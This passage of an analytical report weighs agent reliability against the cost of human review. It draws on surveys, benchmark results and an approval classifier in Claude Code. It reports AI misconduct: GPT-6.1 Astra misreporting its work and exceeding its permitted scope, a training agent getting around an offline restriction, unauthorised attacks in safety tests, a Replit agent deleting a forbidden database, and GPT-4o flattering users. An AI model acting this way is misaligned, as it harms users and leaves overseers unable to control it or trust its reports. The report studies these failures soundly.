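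The exact gap between the two is not very reliable. Each system uses only a limited number of confidence values, so its threshold can't be set finely, and most systems ended up well above the target. Sonnet 5 with its reviewers reached an estimated 85.6%, and GPT-5.4 reached 82.8%. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by so much. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and had to send every case to a reviewer.

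In this job, errors are clearly what keeps people involved. A target of 76% is modest, and at 85% every system needed people to review more than nine cases in ten. Even among the answers that Sonnet 5's policy accepted, about one in six was wrong, based on the published figures. With the $20 review from the earlier example, skipping the check on those answers would save money only if a wrong one cost less than about $150.

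One system, GLM-5.2, failed because its reliability estimate was too uncertain. The estimate was 76.2%, just above the target, but its lower bound was 72.5%, below it. GLM-5.2 needed a person for only 10.9% of cases, so a company that relied on the estimate alone would have deployed it with very little supervision.

### Surveys of companies

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey conducted in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Across the whole sample, no more than 12% of respondents said their company was scaling agents in any single function.

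Large and small companies can buy the same models, so model accuracy alone doesn't explain why only the large ones moved ahead. Large companies may have more money and staff to connect agents to their systems. Part of the gap may also exist because they have more functions in which they could use an agent, and so more chances to be counted as using one.

Companies that are "scaling" agents may still supervise them, and the survey's results on agents don't show how often a person checks their work. The figures also need some caution because McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and respondents described their own companies. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026) points out that McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world output and that the survey can't establish causes. It also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, based on nearly 6,000 executives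 in four countries, in which 69% of companies used AI and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. In McKinsey's survey, 37% saw some contribution to operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The surveys asked different people different questions, but both results could mean that agents have spread widely and still need so much checking that they save little, or that companies haven't yet reorganized their work around them.

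### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, and OpenAI had planned to offer it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and its reports to users.

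According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the same model had become less likely to stop before a task is complete, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles.

After the decision, OpenAI said it would investigate what had made the model worse in these respects and keep refining the underlying model, which may contribute to later versions of GPT-6. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes another decision from that month. An agent in training had got around a restriction meant to keep it offline. Monitoring alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable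 models until it had better precautions. It said that the agent ran on a different model.

The three articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal report about the shelved release, and none says how often GPT-6.1 Astra acted outside its scope. They do show that a developer with a strong commercial interest in autonomous agents held one back because of how it behaved. The decision also kept the model from ChatGPT users, who would mostly have used it as an assistant.

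### Is leaving the authorised scope a per-step error?

The chance of a scope failure compounds over steps, as the chance of an ordinary mistake does. Wang and colleagues distinguish a run that reaches its goal from one that also complies with policy, which requires the agent to be authorised to take every action in the run. If each step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of going out of scope, an agent has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps and a 39% chance in 1,000. A developer could therefore include scope failures in *p* by counting unauthorised steps as wrong.

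But a developer who measures *p* by whether a step advances the task will count many unauthorised steps as correct. The agent that renamed its account to "Alex Turner" was trying to reach a colleague, and Wang and colleagues remark that no single step in that run was a familiar kind of model error. Scores for task completion and for staying in scope can also move in opposite directions, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports a similar pattern in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the already released GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks.

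Retries and votes work less well against scope failures, because a model that treats a restriction as an obstacle to get past will probably do so every time. These failures may also cluster where an agent gets stuck, in which case their number depends more on how often the agent is blocked than on the length of the run.

An agent's false report of what it did also makes review less useful. Suppose reviewers rely on the agent's own summary and so catch only 20% of failures instead of 80%. In the $500 example, the success rate above which skipping review saves money falls from 95% to 80%, but only because review has become less effective. At the new break-even point the company loses $100 per task on average with or without a reviewer, up from $25. For most $500 tasks it would then make sense not to use the agent, which is close to what OpenAI decided on behalf of its customers.

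OpenAI's decision therefore supports the claim that unreliability limits unsupervised deployment only if reliability includes staying within bounds and reporting honestly. It counts against the narrower claim that agents need supervision because their individual steps are not accurate enough.

### Other bottlenecks

Several other factors could keep an agent under supervision even if its steps were nearly perfect. The table shows where each would enter the decision rule.

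| Bottleneck | Effect in the rule | Would more accurate steps help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Lowers *P*, since the agent may do the wrong job well | Little, unless the agent asks |
| Missing context or memory | Lowers *P* | Partly |
| Security | Lets an attacker choose when the agent fails, and raises *L* | Little |
| Liability | Raises *L*, or makes review compulsory | Only if review is optional |
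| Running cost | Adds to the price of every attempt | Yes, through fewer retries |
| Integration | Keeps the agent from acting at all, or narrows its work | No |

Wang and colleagues provide a rough measure of how often unclear goals lead to failure. In 13 of the 95 failed runs they examined, the fault arose when the system set the goal, constraints and permissions. Ten of those 13 involved messages or delegation between agents. The share might be higher in ordinary offices, where instructions are vaguer than the study's benchmark questions.

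In an interview for Chaney's *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (2026), Suman Debnath of the cloud company Crusoe repeats the compounding arithmetic (seven steps at 90% accuracy succeed 48% of the time) but blames most failures on the software around the model. In his experience with corporate customers at Amazon's cloud business, the model performed well, but the surrounding system didn't handle errors properly, keep track of its progress or cope with faulty connections. Debnath has spent nearly two decades on distributed computing and works for a company that sells infrastructure, which may incline him towards that diagnosis.

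His view is hard to distinguish from the rival one using success rates alone. If an agent books the wrong meeting room because nobody gave it the new floor plan, the error lowers *p* just as a misreading would. To tell the two apart, a company would have to give the same model better information and measure how much its success rate improved. When Sholto Douglas went from blaming missing nines of reliability to blaming missing context in 2025, he was partly changing his prediction of how that experiment would turn out.

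Pan and colleagues found that practitioners put output quality ahead of security, partly because restrictions adopted for other reasons, such as read-only access, also kept agents secure. These restrictions matter because 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. Debnath cites a security firm's estimate that 90% of agents hold more permissions than they need. An average success rate is a poor measure of this risk, because if an agent mishandles one message in 10,000, an attacker who can identify that kind of message will send it every time.

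The survey contains less about liability. Only 17% of Pan and colleagues' respondents put compliance first, and 3% governance, which suggests that legal duties don't dominate the work of building an agent. But the respondents were technical staff, and a company's lawyers or insurers might answer differently. Where a law or contract requires a person to sign off, the reviewer must stay however reliable the agent becomes. Some agents that deal with outside customers already require human approval at critical steps, although Pan and colleagues attribute this to trust and economic consequences as well as liability.

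The two surveys seem to disagree about running costs. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that the cost of operating AI had constrained how much they used it, while the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed a year earlier called running costs negligible next to the pay of the doctors and senior engineers whose time they saved. Running costs could well matter more to a company that uses agents for cheaper work or at much larger scale. Higher accuracy lowers these costs by reducing repeat attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, provided the attempts are independent.

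Integration problems can cancel the benefit of a better model. Some of the interviewed teams kept old models running alongside new ones because they had tuned their instructions and tests to the old model's behaviour, and these stopped working after the upgrade. For such a team, a new model's higher per-step accuracy doesn't lead to longer runs until someone rebuilds the system around that model.

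### Does the cost of checking matter more than the error rate?

Another argument is that agents' mistakes matter less than the cost of finding them. Suppose a task takes a professional eight hours at $100 an hour, or $800. An agent's attempt costs $40 to run, and checking it takes the professional a fifth as long as doing the task, which costs $160. If checks catch every failure and each attempt is independent, the agent is worth using with review as long as it succeeds more than 25% of the time, because $200 per attempt is a quarter of $800. Making the agent free to run would lower that threshold to 20%, while halving the checking time would lower it to 15%. If checking took as long as doing the work, the agent would not be worth using at any success rate.

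When failures are expensive and reviewers miss some of them, the cost of checking and the cost of errors both matter. The next table uses the same task and assumes that an uncaught failure costs $50,000 and that reviewers catch 80% of failures. It leaves out the cost of redoing work when they catch a failure.

| Agent's success rate | Average cost per task with review | Average cost per task unattended |
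|---|---|---|
| 95% | $700 | $2,540 |
| 99% | $300 | $540 |
| 99.6% | $240 | $240 |
| 99.9% | $210 | $90 |

At a 95% success rate, the reviewed agent is only slightly cheaper than the professional, and the unattended agent would be far too expensive. Raising the rate to 99% saves $400 per task with review but still doesn't justify removing the reviewer. Above 99.6%, almost all the remaining cost of the reviewed agent is the review, and the company saves money by dropping it. For an agent in the middle rows, cheaper review is worth about as much as a large improvement in accuracy. If a review cost $80 instead of $160, the reviewed agent would cost $80 less in every row, and the company should drop the reviewer only above 99.8%.

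Cheaper human review therefore keeps people involved for longer, while cheap automated checks shorten their involvement. If a program catches nine in ten failures and the agent fixes them, a 95% success rate rises to 99.5%, leaving human reviewers far fewer failures to find.

Companies' use of agents partly fits this explanation. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case where quick checks exist. The insurance agent in their study gets its feedback from financial losses or delayed approvals for patients, long after it finishes its work. McKinsey's respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. IT and software engineering involve plenty of work that a program can test, but knowledge management doesn't obviously, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation.

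The error rate matters even where checking is expensive, since nobody would pay to check an agent they knew never failed. But it is hard to know how often an agent fails. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal set of test cases and relied instead on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Such a team may already have an agent good enough to run unsupervised but can't tell, and it still couldn't tell if it switched to a more accurate model.

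## Do assistant users ask for the same reliability that agents need?

Assistant users ask for only some of the reliability that agents need. Chat and autonomous work both require true statements and close attention to instructions. On a long unsupervised run, an agent must also make correct tool calls, keep an accurate record of what it has changed, fix its mistakes and stay within the limits of the task. Chat users have less reason to ask for these things. In surveys they complain about false answers, but they often reward flattery and confidence when they rate single replies. Much of the demand for dependable long runs seems to come from companies that buy agents.

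### A false promise and a deleted database

Rabanser and colleagues describe a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a family funeral. The chatbot told him he could claim a refund within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after the trip. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages. They also describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this.

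A more truthful model would have helped the Air Canada customer but might not have saved the database, because an agent can state a rule correctly and still break it. The table shows roughly where the two uses overlap.

| Quality | Value to a chat user | Value in a long unsupervised run |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | High | High, where the agent acts on them |
| Following instructions | High, usually for one reply at a time | High, over hundreds of steps |
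| Admitting uncertainty | High, since the user can look further | Mixed, since it prevents mistakes but may halt the run |
| Correct tool calls | Some, for example in web searches | High |
| Keeping track of state | Some, in long conversations | High |
| Noticing and repairing errors | Some, since the user can do part of it | High |
| Staying within the task | Limited, since a chatbot can change little | High |

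*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It applies consistency, robustness, predictability and safety to AI systems in general, and adds recoverability and governability for systems that keep memories or act on the outside world.

Admitting uncertainty makes an agent safer but can shorten the time it works alone. Suppose an agent is unsure at 2% of its steps, guesses right half the time, and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 1%, so it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. If it asks a person whenever it is unsure, it makes no mistakes, but half of its runs stop by the 35th step. To work alone for longer, it has to settle its doubts itself. If it could resolve nine in ten of them by looking something up, and asked about the rest, it would have an even chance of completing 346 steps before it needed help.

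### What users complain about

Rabanser and colleagues cite Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* as their evidence of user demand. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. It then used Claude to sort the answers of the 80,508 people who took part. Unreliability came up in 26.7% of the answers about concerns, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Another 10.8% worried that AI is too agreeable.

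Anthropic also counted how often people raised certain benefits and harms anywhere in the interview. Better decisions came up as a benefit in 22% of interviews, and unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions in 37%. Of the five such comparisons Anthropic made, this was the only one in which the harm came up more often. About four in five of the people who raised unreliability had experienced it themselves. One American respondent described having to treat everything as suspect, a permanent "fact-check tax". Here the chat user does the review work described in the previous section.

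The respondents are active users of one product, so people who gave up on AI because of its mistakes are missing. Anthropic also asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's hopes or values, not what developers should fix first, and many respondents named unreliability as one worry among several.

The interviews also suggest that the people who want assistants and the people who want agents overlap. In 13.5% of them, the main hope was for AI to manage daily life, including schedules and other mental chores. One respondent wanted something like a chief executive's personal assistant, who would spot and fix problems early. Someone like that uses a chatbot today but wants an agent, so some chat users already want dependable agents.

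The wider public has other priorities. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, also run in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss worried 64%, dependence on AI for thinking 56% and misinformation 52%. The respondents chose from a list of 20 harms, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the interviews. People were more willing to involve AI in the parts of their work where they thought it did well. But even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted no AI in their own jobs. Greater accuracy would probably persuade some of these people but leave many unconvinced.

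### Tests that pay for guesses

Users' demand for reliability doesn't guarantee that developers will deliver it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of testing models rewards them for making things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

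Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, a model's rate of false output is at least twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in a set that is half true and half false. In that sense, writing only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model can do little more than recall what it has seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

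In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model and could teach it to admit what it doesn't know. Most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing is always the better choice under such grading, since even a model that is only 10% sure averages a tenth of a point by guessing and gets nothing for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, which may still favour a fair answer containing falsehoods over an admission of ignorance. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because the test still rewards guessing when the search fails.

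Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *c* then expects

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. (For a target of 75% the paper gives a penalty of two, but the formula gives three.)

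The same arithmetic applies to unattended work. In the previous section's example, a company should skip the $20 review of a task whose failure would cost $500 only if the agent succeeds more than 95% of the time. A test with matching incentives would deduct 19 points for a wrong answer, or 1,999 points if the failure would cost $50,000. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match penalties to real harms because those harms differ between applications and users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them.

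One of the nine benchmarks is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. A repair scores if it passes the tests, and an agent that stops because it is unsure scores nothing. Training models to do well on such benchmarks therefore also encourages agents to continue when they are unsure. Chatbots and agents can share a fault for the same reason they can share an improvement. OpenAI described a similar trade-off for GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less likely to quit early and more likely to exceed its permissions.

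Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, so at least one developer takes false answers seriously enough to study why the industry's models produce them. But the paper proposes that other organisations change their tests, and a developer that trained its models to abstain before then would rank lower on the leaderboards.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

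OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had asked its testers to concentrate on tone and style, without mentioning flattery. Some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users had rated it well in a live comparison.

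Users' ratings favoured the flattering model, but within a few days their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it. People whom developers pay to compare answers show a similar preference. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that they often choose confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and that models trained on those comparisons pick up the bias.

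A user can judge a reply's tone at once but has to check whether it is true. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to every answer that looks right, and notice only one false answer in five. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then gets approval 86% of the time. "I don't know" would do as well only if 86% of users approved of it. In this example, people who want the truth still train the model to guess, because they miss most of the falsehoods.

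The effect of flattery is less obvious for agents, because no user is present during an unsupervised run. But a model that goes along with whatever its user assumes may start the run from a false premise. It may also describe its work too favorably at the end, and the previous section showed how much an inaccurate report weakens review.

OpenAI responded by changing its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery, and it promised more safeguards for honesty. Developers evidently respond to complaints about truthfulness, although in this case only after the ratings had misled them.

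### Princeton's measurements

If developers were supplying the reliability that long runs need, it should appear in measurements of agents. The most detailed measurements come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, they kept 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks and dropped 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

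Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After every task, they asked the agent to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100.

They scored the agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, the four parts of their definition of reliability. Consistency covers how closely repeated runs match in their results, actions and computing costs. Predictability covers calibration (80% confidence should mean 80% success) and discrimination (higher confidence on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail). An AI model judged safety from the record of each run.

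The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

In the latest results from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the newest models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, are noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability has improved far more slowly. It rose slightly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour is easier to achieve on τ-bench's structured tasks than on GAIA's open-ended ones. The new results also fix several faults in the older ones. Agents had been able to find GAIA's answers, for example in a stored file or in online copies of the benchmark, and the old consistency formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous outcome.

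The 15 agents' scores on GAIA, from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, show why progress has been slow. The last column gives each score's correlation with accuracy, calculated from that page.

| Score on GAIA | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 79.2% | |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
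| Consistency of outcomes | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.57 | −0.32 |

More accurate agents are generally better calibrated, but they are hardly more consistent and, if anything, worse at telling their successes from their failures. With only 15 agents, the last two correlations could easily be due to chance.

Part of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that claimed 75% confidence on every task would get a calibration score of 0.38 at 13% accuracy, the lowest in the table. At 75% accuracy it would score a perfect 1.00 without having learned anything about its limits.

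An agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. For a task with success rate *p̂* over the five runs, the consistency score is (2*p̂* − 1)². Five successes or five failures earn 1, four successes earn 0.36 and three earn 0.04. The least and most accurate agents can therefore both score 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy on purpose. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

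The Princeton results don't show that per-step accuracy has stalled. If a GAIA task fails whenever one of its steps does, as in the formula *pⁿ*, the expected number of errors per task is minus the natural logarithm of the success rate, whatever the number of steps. That is about 2.0 errors for the least accurate agent and 0.23 for the most accurate, a nearly ninefold difference. The estimate is rough, since GAIA mixes easy and hard questions and some failures come from missing ability. Still, someone whose argument depends only on *p* can cite the same tables that show reliability lagging as evidence of strong progress.

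### Which gains reach agents?

Calibration and rule-keeping improved most, and chat users benefit from both. The models showed these improvements while working as agents, so some of what makes a better chatbot carries over to agent work. On τ-bench, for example, the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as those against unauthorised changes and wrong refunds.

The gains depend heavily on the kind of task. Most leading models coped well with reworded instructions on τ-bench, but on GAIA the same kind of rewording sharply reduced several models' accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that τ-bench allows few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, while on GAIA a slightly different reading can send an agent into a different web search, and the effects compound from there. Several models were fairly well calibrated on GAIA, but the paper's charts show most of them still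 severely overconfident on τ-bench.

Other weaknesses would rarely bother a chat user. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that variety can be welcome in a chatbot that suggests ideas, but it is a defect in an unattended process that has to produce the same result every night.

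In the tests described earlier in this report, models that were almost perfect on a single turn differed greatly in how long they could keep a running total, and equally accurate systems needed very different amounts of human review. A good score on single answers therefore does not reliably predict performance on long runs.

How much agents benefit from reliability improvements made for chat users depends on what share of the agents' fatal errors comes from the faults those users complain about. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1% per-step error rate and that 40% of its errors are false statements that it then acts on. Halving the false statements alone would cut the error rate to 0.8% and extend the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 86. Eliminating them would extend it to 115, while halving every kind of error would extend it to 138. Improvements in truthfulness alone can therefore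 extend the horizon only so far, and the limit is low if most errors come from tool calls, lost state or overstepping.

The Princeton study can't supply that share. It evaluates whole runs instead of individual errors, uses one agent design per benchmark, and covers fairly short tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave sessions lasting several hours or days to future research.

### Buyers of agents want reliability too

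Companies that use agents complain about reliability at least as much as chat users do. Fortune (2025) reported that reliability was the top concern among customers using AI agents, with nearly half citing it, according to the research firm CB Insights. In the same article, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described reliability as a problem of long runs. He said that if a model with a 1% error rate plans over 5,000 steps, the errors build up like compound interest and the result is random.

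Business customers also measure reliability. The customer-service company Zendesk told VentureBeat that after it moved to OpenAI's GPT-5, its system handed over more than 20% fewer cases. The company also said the model kept its structure across long workflows and missed fewer details. Zendesk described the drop in handovers as solving 20% more problems, but that is true only if the old model had handed over half of its cases. If the old model had handed over 30%, a 20% reduction would mean about 9% more cases solved. Handovers are also an imperfect measure, because an agent that wrongly treats a problem as solved won't hand it over.

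A buyer like Zendesk rewards correct tool calls and an accurate memory of the case much more directly than a thumbs-up does. Chat users of the same model get some of the benefit without asking for it, because the model misses fewer details and follows instructions more closely.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement each group of customers has brought about. The Princeton results fit either explanation. Chat users would want better calibration, while a company would want its customer-service agent to make fewer wrong refunds, as the agents tested on τ-bench did. Both groups probably matter, and some people belong to both, such as the interview respondent who wanted a personal assistant.

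The answer matters to anyone hoping to influence the technology. If demand from chat users drives reliability work, funding research on hallucination may well let agents run longer, as the seven claims imply. If demand from agent buyers drives it, developers would do much of that research anyway, so the funding would do less to advance autonomous agents.

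## When AI becomes more reliable, do people use it as a helper or let it work alone?

People do both. Early gains in accuracy help a person who checks every step about as much as they help an agent working alone. Later gains mostly benefit unattended work, because reading every step takes nearly as long no matter how rarely the AI makes a mistake. Users of coding agents check individual actions less as they gain experience, but most still choose the goal and judge the result, so much unattended work is part of a job that a person directs.

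### What a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose a person checks each of an AI system's 1,000 steps and corrects the mistakes. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% reduces her corrections from ten to one. It also lets the system run unattended ten times as long, on average, before it makes a mistake.

The two gains aren't equally valuable, however. If each correction takes five minutes, the improvement saves her 45 minutes. Another tenfold improvement, to 99.99%, saves her only 4.5 minutes, but the agent could again run ten times as long unattended.

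She also has to find the mistakes. If she needs 15 seconds to read each step, reading all 1,000 takes 250 minutes, however accurate the AI is. The table shows how much work she can get through in an eight-hour day.

| Per-step accuracy | Correction time per 1,000 steps | Steps she can read and correct in a day | Unattended run at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 minutes | 640 | 7 steps |
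| 99% | 50 minutes | 1,600 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 5 minutes | 1,882 | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 30 seconds | 1,916 | 6,931 steps |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 90% to 99% per step lets a reviewer handle two and a half times as many steps. Raising it further adds at most a fifth, because she could read only 1,920 steps a day even if the AI made no mistakes. With these figures, the benefit begins to fade at about 95% accuracy, where she spends as much time correcting as reading. If mistakes took longer to fix, it would begin to fade at a higher accuracy.

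As accuracy improves, she also overlooks fewer mistakes, which may matter more than the time she saves. If she misses one mistake in five and each missed mistake costs $500, going from 99% to 99.9% avoids $900 of damage per 1,000 steps, and reaching 99.99% avoids another $90. These savings are larger than the value of her time saved, but they shrink just as fast with each improvement.

The gains from unattended work are also limited, because longer runs are valuable only to people with longer jobs to delegate. At 99.9% reliability per step, an agent that books trips in eight steps already succeeds 99.2% of the time, so further accuracy matters mainly if a failed booking is expensive. The forecast that later gains will go mainly to autonomous use therefore depends on there being enough long or high-stakes jobs, which software and research probably provide.

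### When the reader stops reading

The table assumes that she keeps reading every step. If she stops, she saves 250 minutes per 1,000 steps, more than fifty times what she would save if accuracy rose from 99.9% to 99.99%. Under the rule that weighs the cost of review against the cost of failure, if her time costs $100 an hour, stopping makes sense when an unnoticed mistake costs less than about $60 at 99% accuracy, or about $530 at 99.9%.

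A gain in accuracy that saves a few minutes for someone who still reads the AI's output carefully can save hours for someone who stops reading it as a result. The second user might say that her assistant has improved, but by the definitions used here she is now using an agent, even if the software is the same. The claim that accuracy gains mainly benefit autonomous use is therefore partly true by definition, because the users who save the most time no longer count as assisted users.

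### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it work alone more often than new users did. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 did it in over 40%.

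Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise instead of stopping. Users who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, so interruptions become more common when they let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

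That is plausible, but users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to continue, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Anthropic also notes that some users may have just taken a while to change a default setting, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

More accurate models don't seem to have been the main cause of longer runs. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic points out that the growth was smooth, whereas better models should have caused a jump with each release. It suggests that trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the longest turns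 are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Figures from Anthropic's staff fit the reliability argument better. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff also gained experience over those months, so either that or the agent's improvement could explain the drop in interventions.

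### A classifier in place of the approver

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking users to approve each action by default in new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier instead reviews the actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow.

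Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the checks. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. They evidently cared more about what the agent set out to do than about its individual commands.

Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total to 943. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session,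 but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences. The test also leaves out how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, which matters to anyone waiting for a result. Even so, a person who approves nearly everything provides much less supervision than she appears to, and letting the agent work unattended may change little except her workload. In this case, a check that takes less human effort and a company's choice of default setting extended unattended work without requiring more accurate steps.

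### Counting people or counting output

Most people who use ChatGPT or OpenAI's agent Codex still use AI as a conversational helper, but companies get most of their text from these products through delegated work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) compared the use of ChatGPT, which is mostly conversational, with that of Codex in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used Codex, but it generated 16.5% of the output that personal accounts received from the two products. Among users with business accounts, 17.3% used Codex, and it generated 63.3% of the output.

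Measuring AI use by the amount of text generated exaggerates the shift to agents. OpenAI notes in *How enterprises put AI to work* that agents typically generate more text because they carry out longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues doubt that capability alone drives adoption, because if it did, similar groups should use the same model in similar ways. They point instead to differences in access to files, workers' skills and how work is reviewed.

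Work that a company delegates to an agent may still involve a person. In a 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use on its chat website. Yet in its autonomy study, it estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through that interface involved a person in some way. The estimate is an upper bound, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is least practical.

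### One person and twenty agents

The distinction between helper and autonomous worker is hardest to apply when one person supervises twenty agents. If each agent takes 1,000 steps a day, the supervisor can read less than 10% of the 20,000 steps.

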